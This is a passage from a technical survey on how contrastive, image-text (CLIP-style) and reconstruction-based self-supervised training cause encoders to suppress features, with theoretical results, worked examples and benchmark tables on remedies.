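Luthra and colleagues' ranking by stability cannot determine which of two features the encoder will learn when every augmentation preserves both, because the two are tied at the top. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) worked out what breaks the tie in a simple model. Each input contains a class feature (cat or dog), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of K − 2 irrelevant features such as the background, and noise. The encoder is linear, has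 p outputs, and is trained with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of InfoNCE.

The researchers list the variances of the K features and add one entry with the value 1. They divide the variance of each irrelevant feature by K − 2, since it appears in only 1/(K − 2) of the inputs. If p is at most K and the class feature is not among the p largest entries, some encoders that reach the lowest loss still keep the class, but the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest weights, drops it entirely.

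For example, suppose the variance is 1 for fluffiness, 0.9 for lawn or forest, 0.64 for cat or dog, and 0.5 for a second background feature. A minimum-norm encoder with three outputs uses them for the added entry, fluffiness, and lawn or forest, so it can't tell cats from dogs. It could if it had a fourth output, or if the variance of lawn or forest were below 0.64.

The theorem concerns the smallest weights, but training uses gradient descent, which may not find them. In simulations with the linear model, gradient descent behaved as predicted. The encoder lost the class feature once an irrelevant feature had higher variance, and it could learn either feature when their variances were equal. No one has proved that gradient descent always favours small weights under this kind of loss.

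Experiments with deeper networks show the same trend. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100 photographs and trained networks of increasing width, which also enlarged the embedding. Accuracy on 20 broad classes rose from 23.5% at the smallest width to 57.4% at the largest. But the wider networks also had more capacity in every layer, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole gain.

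A larger embedding does not always help. A second theorem covers the case where there are so many irrelevant features that each training image has its own, and the augmentations slightly disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones unchanged. The minimum-norm encoder then drops the class feature at any embedding size. This fits the RandBit results with 15 bits, where enlarging the embedding did not help. It also fits an experiment by Li and colleagues on digits pasted over photographs, where doubling SimCLR's embedding from 512 to 1,024 dimensions left digit accuracy at about 16%.

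### Temperature and harder negatives

If training favours the easy feature because it separates the images too well, one response is to make the images harder to separate. Lowering the temperature does this by giving more weight to the negatives most similar to the image, and another method picks those negatives more often. Robinson and colleagues found that, on Trifeature, both changes improved the representation of shape and texture but made that of colour worse.

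They also explain why hard negatives can suppress features. Suppose each batch contains arrows of only one colour. Colour can't help the encoder find an arrow's partner, so it has to use direction. To minimise the loss, it must also spread the arrows of each colour evenly over the circle. Red and blue arrows then have the same distribution of embeddings, which is what suppressing colour means. Hard negatives approximate this situation because they resemble the image in the features the encoder already uses.

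The trade-off is not always this simple. In the two-digit experiment, a lower temperature delayed the loss of the small digit and did little harm to the large one. *Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) reports Trifeature shape accuracy of 0.66, 0.81 and 0.44 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Colour accuracy was 1.00 at all three, so a developer could find the best temperature, the middle one, only by testing for shape. On RandBit images, lower temperatures helped slightly when bits were added but gave a worse encoder when none were.

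### Perturbing features already learned

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to avoid the trade-off. For each image, it shifts the partner's embedding away from the image and the negatives' embeddings towards it, in the directions that raise the loss most. In the InfoNCE formula, this means subtracting a small number ε from the partner's similarity and adding ε to each negative's. In the earlier example with three photographs, an ε of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.44, which increases the pressure on the encoder to find further differences between the images. Training averages this loss with the ordinary one, which still rewards the features already learned.

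The method improved colour, shape and texture together on Trifeature at all three temperatures tested. Gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%, and on lung scans the R² for a measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.57 to 0.62.

It did not work when suppression was severe. Zhang, Lan and colleagues compared several remedies on Trifeature and on CIFAR photographs with an unrelated MNIST digit added as a fourth channel. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers. Feature dropout perturbs the input image instead of the embedding, and the temperature schedule varies the temperature during training.

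| Method | Shape | Texture | Colour | Photograph's class | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Temperature schedule | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Implicit feature modification | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Feature dropout | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Learning in stages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Implicit feature modification made shape decodable again, but decoding of the photograph's class was still at chance. Feature dropout improved decoding of the photograph's class but worsened it for almost every other feature.

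### Learning in stages

The last row of the table shows Zhang, Lan and colleagues' own method. They train an encoder as usual, then cluster the images by their embeddings. Images in a cluster tend to share the features that the encoder learned, such as colour. In the next stage, they train a new encoder with negatives drawn only from the image's own cluster. Colour no longer helps to distinguish these images, so the encoder has to learn other features. After three stages, they concatenate the encoders' embeddings.

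Concatenation is essential because each stage still trades one feature for another, as the theory of hard negatives predicts, and the method keeps the lost features by saving the earlier encoders. In a longer run with photographs and digits, the encoder relied on digits for the first stages, then switched abruptly to photographs at a later one and became worse at digits. The method takes three times as much training as the SimCLR baseline and produces an embedding three times as long, though the extra size alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.29 to 0.87. The number of stages is limited because each one divides the clusters further and every cluster must hold enough images to fill a batch.

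### Adding a predictive loss or labels

Li and colleagues trained the encoder to retain information about the whole image. They hid patches of each image and trained the encoder, together with a decoder, to fill them in, while also training the encoder contrastively. If the encoder doesn't represent the digit, the digit's pixels are filled in wrongly and the predictive loss stays high.

On digits pasted over photographs, frozen SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL encoders all identified the digit with about 15% accuracy. Combining the contrastive loss with a predictive loss, which trains the encoder to fill in patches, gave 88.3%. Accuracy on the background object was slightly lower, at 46.5% compared with 49.0% for the best of the other encoders. On photographs of faces, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.2% for gender and from 44.5% to 50.0% for age, but fell by about one point for ethnicity. The gains were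 much larger than the losses, so the predictive loss reduces suppression overall, but it also makes the encoder retain detail that may not be needed. Filling in patches without the contrastive loss gave only 43.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.0% for the combination.

Much of the difference disappears if the encoder isn't frozen. When the researchers retrained all the weights with digit labels, SimCLR reached 92.4% and their method 93.3%. A network trained on the labels from scratch did just as well, so SimCLR's score doesn't show that its original embedding contained the digits.

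Labels can also help during pretraining. Xue and colleagues averaged the contrastive loss with a version that treats any two images of the same class as a positive pair. Digit accuracy on RandBit images rose from 61.2% to 79.4%. This method works only for labelled features.

### Larger datasets and newer losses

Most of these controlled experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks with about 25 million parameters or fewer, compared with 7 billion for DINOv3. They show how suppression works but not how severe it is in the largest current encoders.

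More data does not necessarily fix this problem. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) studied a model trained contrastively to match sounds with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised the model's keyword-spotting accuracy from 0.133 to 0.894 but lowered its emotion-recognition accuracy from 0.348 to 0.211. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter changed the emotion score by less than 0.001. The captions also described the scene, so the model could match a clip to "a man yelling, ducks nearby" by detecting the ducks.

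The same amount of exposure to only 7,442 clips, in which actors speak twelve fixed sentences in different moods, raised the emotion score to 0.508, while keyword accuracy fell by five points. Acted speech resembles the emotion test, which might account for some of the gain. But Tonmoy also kept the original 29,428 recordings and simplified their captions so that they differed only in emotion, and the score rose by 8.9 points. The score depended on whether the model needed emotion to tell the clips apart. The same problem affects encoders trained on images and text. Bleeker (2024) found in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* that two remedies only partly reduced it.

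Newer losses have had mixed results. *InfoNCE* (Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues, 2024) generalises the loss to allow for features that vary by different amounts between views. Encoders trained with this loss recovered more of the lost information on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but were less accurate on later tasks. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) repeats the shortcut experiment with a distinctive watermark in the corner of each photograph. Once SimCLR had learned the watermark, its loss quickly dropped to zero. The paper proposes an objective that avoids this shortcut.

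In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train the encoder to make the spread between images large relative to the spread between views of one image. In one simulated run with two informative inputs and 16 noisy ones, a classifier on their embeddings was 85.3% accurate, compared with 58.0% on SimCLR's. The medical evidence is much more limited. After pretraining on blood-cell images and retraining with labels, their method diagnosed a form of leukaemia correctly in 18 of 24 patients, compared with 16 for SimCLR.

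The clearest recent gain came from using knowledge of how the images divide into parts. In *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) used tissue images in which each channel shows the location of one protein. They reserved a section of the embedding for each channel and trained it to match a separate embedding of that channel, so an easy channel could not crowd out a subtle one. Accuracy at identifying T cells, a type of immune cell, rose from 0.55 to 0.85 with SimCLR and from 0.57 to 0.81 with VICReg, a method without negatives. Accuracy on an easier cell-type task hardly changed. The method needs images that someone can divide into meaningful parts beforehand, and it protects a subtle feature only if the division separates it from the easy ones.

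## Image-text training and the details captions leave out

A caption can also serve as the second view of a photograph. The encoder can then lose details that the caption omits, just as it loses a random tint. Training can suppress even details that the caption mentions.

### How CLIP learns from captions

The best-known example of image-text training is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions. For a batch of K photographs and their captions, the program computes the cosine similarity of every photograph to every caption. It then computes two InfoNCE losses, one for identifying each photograph's caption among the K captions and one for identifying each caption's photograph among the K photographs, and averages them.

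After training, the cosine similarity serves as a match score for any picture and any text. To classify a picture, an engineer can compare it with "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and pick the text with the highest score. People also use the score to search image collections, and sometimes use it as a reward. Many open-source multimodal models (language models that accept pictures) process pictures with CLIP's image encoder.

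### What captions omit

In image-text training, what counts as style depends on the people who write the captions. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a counterpart of the content–style theorem for this case in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. They assume that each image comes from continuous variables such as shape, size and colour, plus some noise, and that its caption omits some of these variables and may get others wrong. If someone captions a picture of a large black cat "a red cat", the size is missing and the colour is wrong, so only the shape is reliable.

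With f as the image encoder, g as the text encoder and H as entropy, the objective is

E‖f(x) − g(t)‖ − ½ [H(f(x)) + H(g(t))],

where x is an image and t its caption. At the minimum, the embeddings depend only on the variables that captions neither omit nor alter. This holds however the variables depend on each other. But Cai and colleagues note that CLIP's actual loss need not have the same minimum, and their theorem treats the omitted variables as the same for every caption.

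Real captions mention details such as colour only some of the time. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) point out that the image encoder produces its embedding without seeing the caption, so it does best by encoding what captions usually mention, which is mostly the names of the main objects. To test this, they made images of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, then changed how many of these attributes the captions mentioned while keeping the images the same. They traced the encoder's bias towards objects to the gap between what the images contained and what the captions described. In existing models, however, a stronger bias towards objects did not in itself mean worse performance on attributes.

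### What the batch makes unnecessary

Suppose a batch has four photographs with the captions "red cup left of a plate", "dog on a beach", "parked lorry" and "bowl of soup". An encoder that records only the main object gives the first photograph a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of the others. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss for choosing the right caption is 0.003 nats. Recording the cup's colour and position as well might raise the first similarity to 0.9, but this would reduce the loss by only about 0.002 nats, because the word "cup" is already enough to find the match.

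If a red cup to the right of a plate replaces the soup, an encoder that ignores position gives both cup captions a similarity of 0.8. The loss rises to 0.69 nats, the same as if each caption had a probability of one half. Encoding position can now reduce the loss by almost 0.7 nats, although the first photograph and its caption haven't changed.

CLIP's batches had 32,768 image-caption pairs, so the word "cup" alone would not be enough to match an image to its caption. Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions a cup, one in 20 of those also mentions a plate, and one in 10 of those also mentions red. A batch then has about 33 captions that mention a cup, but an average of only 0.16 other captions with all three words. The encoder therefore gains a lot by recording the cup, the plate and the colour. Recording position can help only when another caption has the same three words, which happens in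 about one batch in seven.

CLIP can recognise a Bernese mountain dog but can't tell left from right. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) suggest this is because a large batch contains several breeds of dog but rarely contains two captions that differ only in a preposition.

### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, to find details that CLIP misses. They searched two large image collections for pairs of photographs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and wrote 300 questions about the visible differences in 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

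People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A multimodal model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 points below people. The models date from late 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds. They then tested ten CLIP-style models directly on 15 pairs of photographs of each kind, asking each model to match the two photographs in a pair to two captions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three models matched correctly. Guessing would give about 25%.

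| Kind of difference | OpenAI CLIP (0.4 billion parameters) | DFN (1 billion) | EVA-02 (5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| Presence of specific features | 13 | 27 | 20 |
| State and condition | 20 | 73 | 67 |
| Quantity and count | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| Position and relations | 13 | 27 | 27 |
| Colour and appearance | 53 | 67 | 67 |
| Structure | 20 | 47 | 27 |
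| Text in the image | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Viewpoint | 13 | 53 | 33 |
| Average | 19 | 39 | 33 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data help only with colour and state, but viewpoint scores also improved in some models. A single pair changes a score by almost 7 points, so small differences in the table mean little. The models are more clearly weak on orientation and text, since none of the ten scored above 27% on either.

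It is harder to establish that CLIP's encoder causes the errors of multimodal models built on it. Tong and colleagues found that two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Adding DINOv2's features to LLaVA also improved its answers. But *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) describes a way to match that improvement without a new encoder. The method compares LLaVA-1.5's word probabilities with and without the picture, and favours the words that the picture makes more likely.

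The form of the question also affects how accurately a model reports details. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses 101 photographs from pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically. GPT-4o answered 60% of the yes-or-no questions about them correctly, but described the same details correctly 84% of the time. The correct answer was always "no", so a tendency to say yes may explain part of the gap. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro's yes-or-no score rose from 50% to 64% when it was asked for a description first, so it could evidently detect some details that it had missed when answering directly.

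More recent open models still have trouble with fine detail. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, asked InternVL3 about photographs of birds. Its average accuracy was 47% for the colours of body parts, 50% for patterns and 31% for shapes. They also found errors that did not come from the image encoder. On a set of remote-sensing images, a linear probe on LLaVA's visual features identified the category 95% of the time, but LLaVA chose the right answer from a list only 60% of the time.

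A CLIP similarity above 0.95 is weak evidence that the encoder has lost a detail. In the earlier toy embedding, a full cup and an empty one at the right end of the counter have a cosine similarity above 0.999, yet a linear probe separates them perfectly. The pairs were also selected as failures, so they do not show how often CLIP misses such details in ordinary pictures.

### Left, right, on and under

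Kamath and colleagues tested spatial relations with photographs they staged. Their What'sUp benchmark has 205 sets of four photographs, each with the same two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. For each photograph, the model has to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition. It can't get all four right by assuming that mugs are usually on tables.

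People scored 100% on a sample, and chance is 25%. The smaller of two CLIP models scored 31.0% and the larger 26.1%. The best of the 18 models scored 47.8%, and it had also been trained on questions about images.

They also tested whether changing an object's position shifts the image embedding in a consistent direction. They took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. If the encoder represented "on" and "under" consistently, the result should have been closest to a bowl on the table. This worked in only 9% of cases across four CLIP models, compared with 61% for the same test with colours. Random choice would have scored 25%. Prepositions scored lower than that perhaps because the shift was often too small to move the result away from the bowl under the table.

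The training captions help explain this. Kamath and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs, and found common spatial prepositions in only about 0.2% of the captions. Even when these words appeared, they were often ambiguous, since "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture. Some added no information, because a reader could guess without seeing the picture that a house is above the water.

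Part of the problem is that captions rarely use the tested prepositions. The word "background" appears in 0.84% of captions, about four times as often as all those prepositions together. When the researchers asked which object was "in the background" instead of which was "behind" the other, accuracy rose from 52% to 67%, where chance is 50%.

But further training on four million captions with prepositions raised the What'sUp score only from 31.0% to 33.1%. The researchers then added a false copy of each caption with the preposition reversed, so CLIP had to use position to choose correctly. CLIP learned to narrow the choice to the true caption and its false copy but could not reliably choose between them. Since this training rewarded learning the distinction, something else in the encoders or the training procedure must have prevented CLIP from learning it.

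### Which colour belongs to which object

Attribute binding means connecting each attribute to the right object. A picture of an orange square and a blue triangle should match "an orange square and a blue triangle" better than "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on such choices in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLIP picked the correct caption 50% to 56% of the time on three sets of synthetic images, where chance is 50%.

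Addition shows how this can happen. Suppose the caption's embedding is the sum of one vector for each of "orange", "square", "blue" and "triangle". Both captions contain the same words, so they have the same sum and the same similarity to any picture. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the image encoder faces a similar problem. An image with two objects has to be similar to the captions of both, and they show that under idealised conditions its best embedding points in the direction of the sum of the two objects' embeddings. If colouring an object red adds the same vector p whatever the object is, and colouring it black adds q, the embedding of a red car and a black ball points in the direction of

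(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p + q,

where δ is a small constant. A black car and a red ball give the same expression, so no score computed from the embedding could separate the two images. Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining CLIP or transforming its embeddings cannot solve the problem.

Trained encoders do not fit these assumptions exactly. Koishigarina and colleagues used a linear probe to read each object's colour from CLIP's image embeddings, with 96% accuracy on one synthetic dataset. They suggest that both encoders record which colour belongs to which object, but in different directions. If the image encoder recorded this in coordinate 7 and the text encoder in coordinate 9, swapping the colours would barely change the score, because cosine similarity multiplies coordinate 7 only by coordinate 7.

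They tested this explanation by multiplying the text embedding by a matrix before computing the similarity. They trained only the matrix, using correct captions and captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy on the synthetic set rose from 58% to 95%. Contrary to Kang and colleagues' conclusion, a linear transformation can therefore fix much of the binding problem, at least in simple scenes. The probe's accuracy fell to about 60% when the image contained many objects, so some of the information may be lost in crowded scenes.

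### Attempts at repair

A common test of these repairs is SugarCrepe, in which a model chooses between a true caption and a slightly altered one. In its "swap" questions, the altered caption switches two words of the true one. Koishigarina and colleagues raised CLIP's swap score from 62% to 74% with the matrix trained on real photographs. NegCLIP, an earlier model whose developers retrained all of CLIP's weights with shuffled captions as negatives, scored 75%. The matrix has about 262,000 numbers to train, compared with 151 million for NegCLIP, and existing image embeddings don't need to be recomputed. But the matrix slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects.

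Kang and colleagues instead keep the separate vectors for words and image patches. They compute the similarity of every word to every patch, which gives a grid of numbers, and train a small network to turn the grid into a match score. Words such as "left of" get fixed rows in the grid, because CLIP's own vectors for them carry little spatial information. The What'sUp score rose from 30.5% to 63.7%. The score on a harder colour-and-shape test, where chance is 25%, rose from 20.2% to 39.9%. A search engine with this method would have to store many vectors for every image and run the network on every candidate caption.

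*ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also matches words to patches, but without further training. It moves each object's vector towards that object's own attribute and away from the other attributes in the caption. In the paper's example, CLIP matches a photograph of a blue scooter in front of a green car more strongly to "blue vintage car" than to "green vintage car".

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) didn't add false captions. They trained the image embedding to match short phrases from the true caption, such as "a red couch", as well as the full caption. A long caption has so many words that the encoder can usually match it to its image without connecting colours to objects. But a batch may well contain one image with a grey couch and another with a red coat, so matching "a red couch" to the right image requires the encoder to connect the two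 words. A second loss uses each phrase to select relevant image patches during training, and the finished model runs exactly like the original.

The table compares this method with others. SugarCrepe++ is a stricter test in which two correct captions must both outscore the wrong one, so chance accuracy is about 33%. The last column gives accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without further training. SigLIP is a later CLIP-type model, and DAC-LLM is an earlier attempt to fix the problem by using denser captions and false ones.

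| Model | SugarCrepe, added words | SugarCrepe, swapped words | SugarCrepe++, swapped words | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.0 | 62.7 | 45.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 85.8 | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 93.7 | 74.6 | 32.2 | 51.1 |
| SigLIP | 86.5 | 65.8 | 48.0 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP, further training on the same data | 87.9 | 69.7 | 49.8 | 75.9 |
| SigLIP, concept-centred training | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

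The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because the models differ only in the training objective. Concept-centred training added 3.4 points on swapped words and 5.4 on the stricter version, but lowered the ImageNet score by 2.4 points. About half of the total gain on SugarCrepe's swapped words came from further training on the new data. DAC-LLM shows why the stricter test matters. It scores very well on SugarCrepe but falls to chance on SugarCrepe++, so it probably learned to recognise the way SugarCrepe's captions were altered.

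The benefit was much smaller when Pham and colleagues used the improved encoder in a multimodal model. The average SugarCrepe score rose only from 83.5% to 83.9%, and SugarCrepe++ from 68.1% to 69.7%. With the ordinary SigLIP encoder, the multimodal model already scored 77.0% on swapped words, compared with 65.8% for SigLIP's own match score. This suggests that the frozen encoder contained binding information that the match score did not reflect.

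### Scale or training objective

Yu and colleagues compared how well encoders distinguish similar categories, such as bird species and car models. Moving from the base to the large version of DINOv2 raised average accuracy by 0.6 points, and the next size up added only 0.3. The training method seemed to matter more than size. The base version of DINOv2 beat BEiT3, a larger model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of its input, by 8.1 points on birds and 9.5 on dogs. The two models also learned from different data, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

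More image-text data did not guarantee better features. EVA-CLIP, trained on over two billion image-caption pairs, did no better than DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images. But EVA-CLIP did well compared with most other models. We would expect this if captions teach an encoder the distinctions they name, since people often mention a dog's breed or a car's model in captions.

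The level of detail in the text also matters after pretraining. LLaVA passes its image features through a small adapter so the language model can use them. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier was on average 3.4 points less accurate on the adapted features than on the originals. For birds, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 73.2%. Retraining the adapter on text that named the exact categories raised it only to 75.1%.

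Scale seems to help more with attribute binding than with spatial relations. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, a larger SigLIP scored 72.8% on SugarCrepe's swapped words, close to the 73.1% scored by the smaller encoder with concept-centred training. But on What'sUp, which tests spatial relations, the larger CLIP model did worse than the smaller one, and the biggest gain came from scoring words against image patches instead of comparing pooled text and image embeddings.

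## Predicting pixels compared with predicting embeddings

Contrastive and image-text training compare embeddings with each other, so an encoder can lower its loss by leaving out whatever differs between two views. Reconstruction instead measures error in pixels, so the encoder has to account for colour, texture and lighting whether or not anyone needs them. It can still lose small details that people care about, because an embedding has limited capacity and pixel error gives the most weight to whatever changes the most pixels by the largest amounts.

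### What goes in and what the loss compares

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the masked autoencoder (MAE), the best-known reconstruction method for images. A program cuts a picture into square patches, for example 196 of them, and hides 75% at random. The encoder processes only the 49 visible patches. A second network, the decoder, receives their embeddings and placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted pixels and the true ones. Neighbouring patches look so alike that hiding only a few would let the network fill the gaps by copying. A denoising autoencoder is similar, but the program damages the picture in another way, such as by adding random noise.

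| | Reconstruction | Joint embedding of two views | JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the encoder | A masked or noisy picture | Two altered copies of a picture | The visible part of a picture |
| What the loss compares | Predicted and true pixels | The embeddings of the two copies | The predicted and actual embeddings of the hidden part |
| Protection against collapse | None needed, since a constant embedding cannot rebuild different pictures | Negatives, decorrelation or a slowly updated copy of the encoder | Usually a slowly updated copy of the encoder |

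If the hidden patches cover part of a gravel path, the decoder cannot work out where each stone lies. Ghandikota, in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, points out that squared error is lowest when the decoder outputs the average of all plausible completions, which here would be a grey blur. More training cannot remove the error that remains. A JEPA can reduce its loss further because its target is an embedding, and the encoder can leave the stones out of that embedding.

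### Which features a linear encoder keeps

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out exactly what each objective keeps when the encoder and decoder are linear, so that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Their joint-embedding objective minimises the squared distance between the embeddings of two views. It prevents collapse by requiring the embedding's coordinates to be uncorrelated and each coordinate to have an average square of 1.

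Let C be the covariance matrix of the original images, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Let Σ be the covariance that the augmentation adds. If the alterations preserve the mean, so that the average of all altered copies of an image is the image itself, the solutions are:

- Reconstruction keeps the directions with the largest singular values of C(C + Σ)^(−1/2).
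- Joint embedding keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues of (C + Σ)^(−1/2) C (C + Σ)^(−1/2).

Suppose the features vary independently and the augmentation disturbs each one separately. Then C and C + Σ are both diagonal, so each feature has its own score. If g is a feature's variance and s is the variance that augmentation adds to it, the feature's entry is g in C and g + s in C + Σ. Its score is g/√(g+s) under the first formula and g/(g+s) under the second. An encoder with room for k features keeps the k with the highest scores.

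The joint-embedding score can be derived using a single feature. The feature has variance g + s in an altered view, so the encoder must divide it by √(g+s) to give it an average square of 1. The two views contain the same feature with different noise, so the average squared distance between their embeddings is 2s/(g+s). This equals 2 − 2g/(g+s), so the loss is lowest for the features with the highest g/(g+s). That ratio is also the correlation between the two views, so ranking features by it is a linear version of Luthra and colleagues' ranking by stability.

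A feature helps reconstruction by reducing pixel error. If the encoder drops the feature, the decoder can do no better than output its average value, and the expected squared error is g. If the encoder keeps it, the best linear estimate multiplies the noisy value by g/(g+s), which leaves an error of gs/(g+s). Keeping the feature therefore reduces the error by g²/(g+s), the square of its reconstruction score.

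Doubling a feature's contrast multiplies both g and s by four, which doubles the reconstruction score but leaves the joint-embedding score unchanged. Without augmentation, reconstruction ranks features by variance alone, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. Esser and colleagues note that a linear autoencoder with a single output learns the first principal component. Joint embedding without augmentation gives every feature a score of 1, so it cannot rank them.

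### Shape, colour and a hairline crack

Suppose a factory trains an encoder on photographs of ceramic tiles, and the embedding can hold only two features. The tiles vary in shape and colour, and some have a hairline crack. The augmentations include strong colour jitter but barely alter the cracks.

| Feature | Variance g | Added variance s | Joint embedding, g/(g+s) | Reconstruction, g/√(g+s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
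| Shape | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Hairline crack | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Joint embedding and reconstruction both keep the tile's shape, but joint embedding drops colour while reconstruction drops the crack. Reconstruction favours colour because recording it reduces squared error by 2 units, whereas recording the crack reduces it by less than 0.01. An inspector looking for faulty tiles would need the joint-embedding encoder, while a customer matching tiles to a kitchen would need the reconstruction encoder.

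Either encoder would keep all three features if it had room for them. In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) mixed four signal variables and four distracting ones into 20 observed numbers, then trained encoders with four outputs. As the distraction grew stronger, a variational autoencoder's embedding lost the signal almost completely, while a JEPA that predicted the next time step's embedding kept it. A test with PCA suggests that the autoencoder lost the signal for lack of room, rather than because it was trained on reconstruction. The distraction filled PCA's first four components, but the signal was in the next four, and was easier to recover from them than from the JEPA's embedding. An embedding with eight numbers would have had room for both.

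### Why more data does not repair a mismatch

Van Assel and colleagues divide features into important and irrelevant ones, and ask how strongly the augmentation must disturb the irrelevant ones before the encoder drops them. They call this the alignment between the augmentation and the irrelevant features.

Suppose the factory cares only about shape and cracks, not colour. Joint embedding drops colour once the jitter adds a variance of more than 0.4, a tenth of colour's own variance, because colour's score then falls below that of shape. Reconstruction drops colour in favour of the crack only if the jitter adds a variance of more than 1,676, which is over 400 times colour's own and more than any realistic jitter would add.

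The comparison reverses if colour hardly varies. With a variance of 0.005, encoding colour reduces pixel error less than encoding the crack does, so reconstruction drops colour even without jitter. Joint embedding still needs jitter of a tenth of colour's variance, since an undisturbed feature scores 1 however small its variance. The two methods need equal amounts of jitter when colour's variance is about 0.0105. Van Assel and colleagues prove more generally that reconstruction needs less alignment if every irrelevant feature has a variance below a threshold, and joint embedding needs less if every one is above it. The threshold is η²/δ, where η is the lowest reconstruction score among the important features and δ is their lowest joint-embedding score.

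Collecting more photographs would not help either encoder, although it does help in supervised learning. Colour has no consistent relationship with the label "cracked", so as examples accumulate, the average product of colour and label approaches zero, and so does the weight that a linear classifier gives to colour, whatever the augmentation. A self-supervised encoder has no labels, so more photographs only improve the estimate of colour's variance. That variance stays at 4, so the ranking does not change. Van Assel and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, both kinds of self-supervised encoder recover the right features only if the alignment is above the threshold for that objective.

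They checked this with linear encoders on images of handwritten digits with 50 added noise features. With weak noise, reconstruction did well under any augmentation, while joint embedding needed some alignment. With strong noise, reconstruction failed even with large samples unless the alignment was very high. They saw the same pattern with images of clothing and Japanese characters, and with measurements of gene activity in single cells.

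### Training on corrupted photographs

Van Assel and colleagues also trained deep networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They corrupted each training image once and used that same corrupted version throughout training, so the corruption was part of the data and not an augmentation. They compared MAE with BYOL and DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3 that matches the embeddings of two views. The table gives linear probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe of five corruption levels, and the relative drop averaged over the three corruptions.

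| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |

MAE's accuracy fell about twice as far as DINO's and BYOL's, which is consistent with the theory's prediction for strong irrelevant variation. DINO is a better comparison than BYOL because it used the same architecture as MAE. But each method used its own standard augmentations, and DINO's and BYOL's include blurring, which resembles some of the corruptions and may explain part of their advantage.

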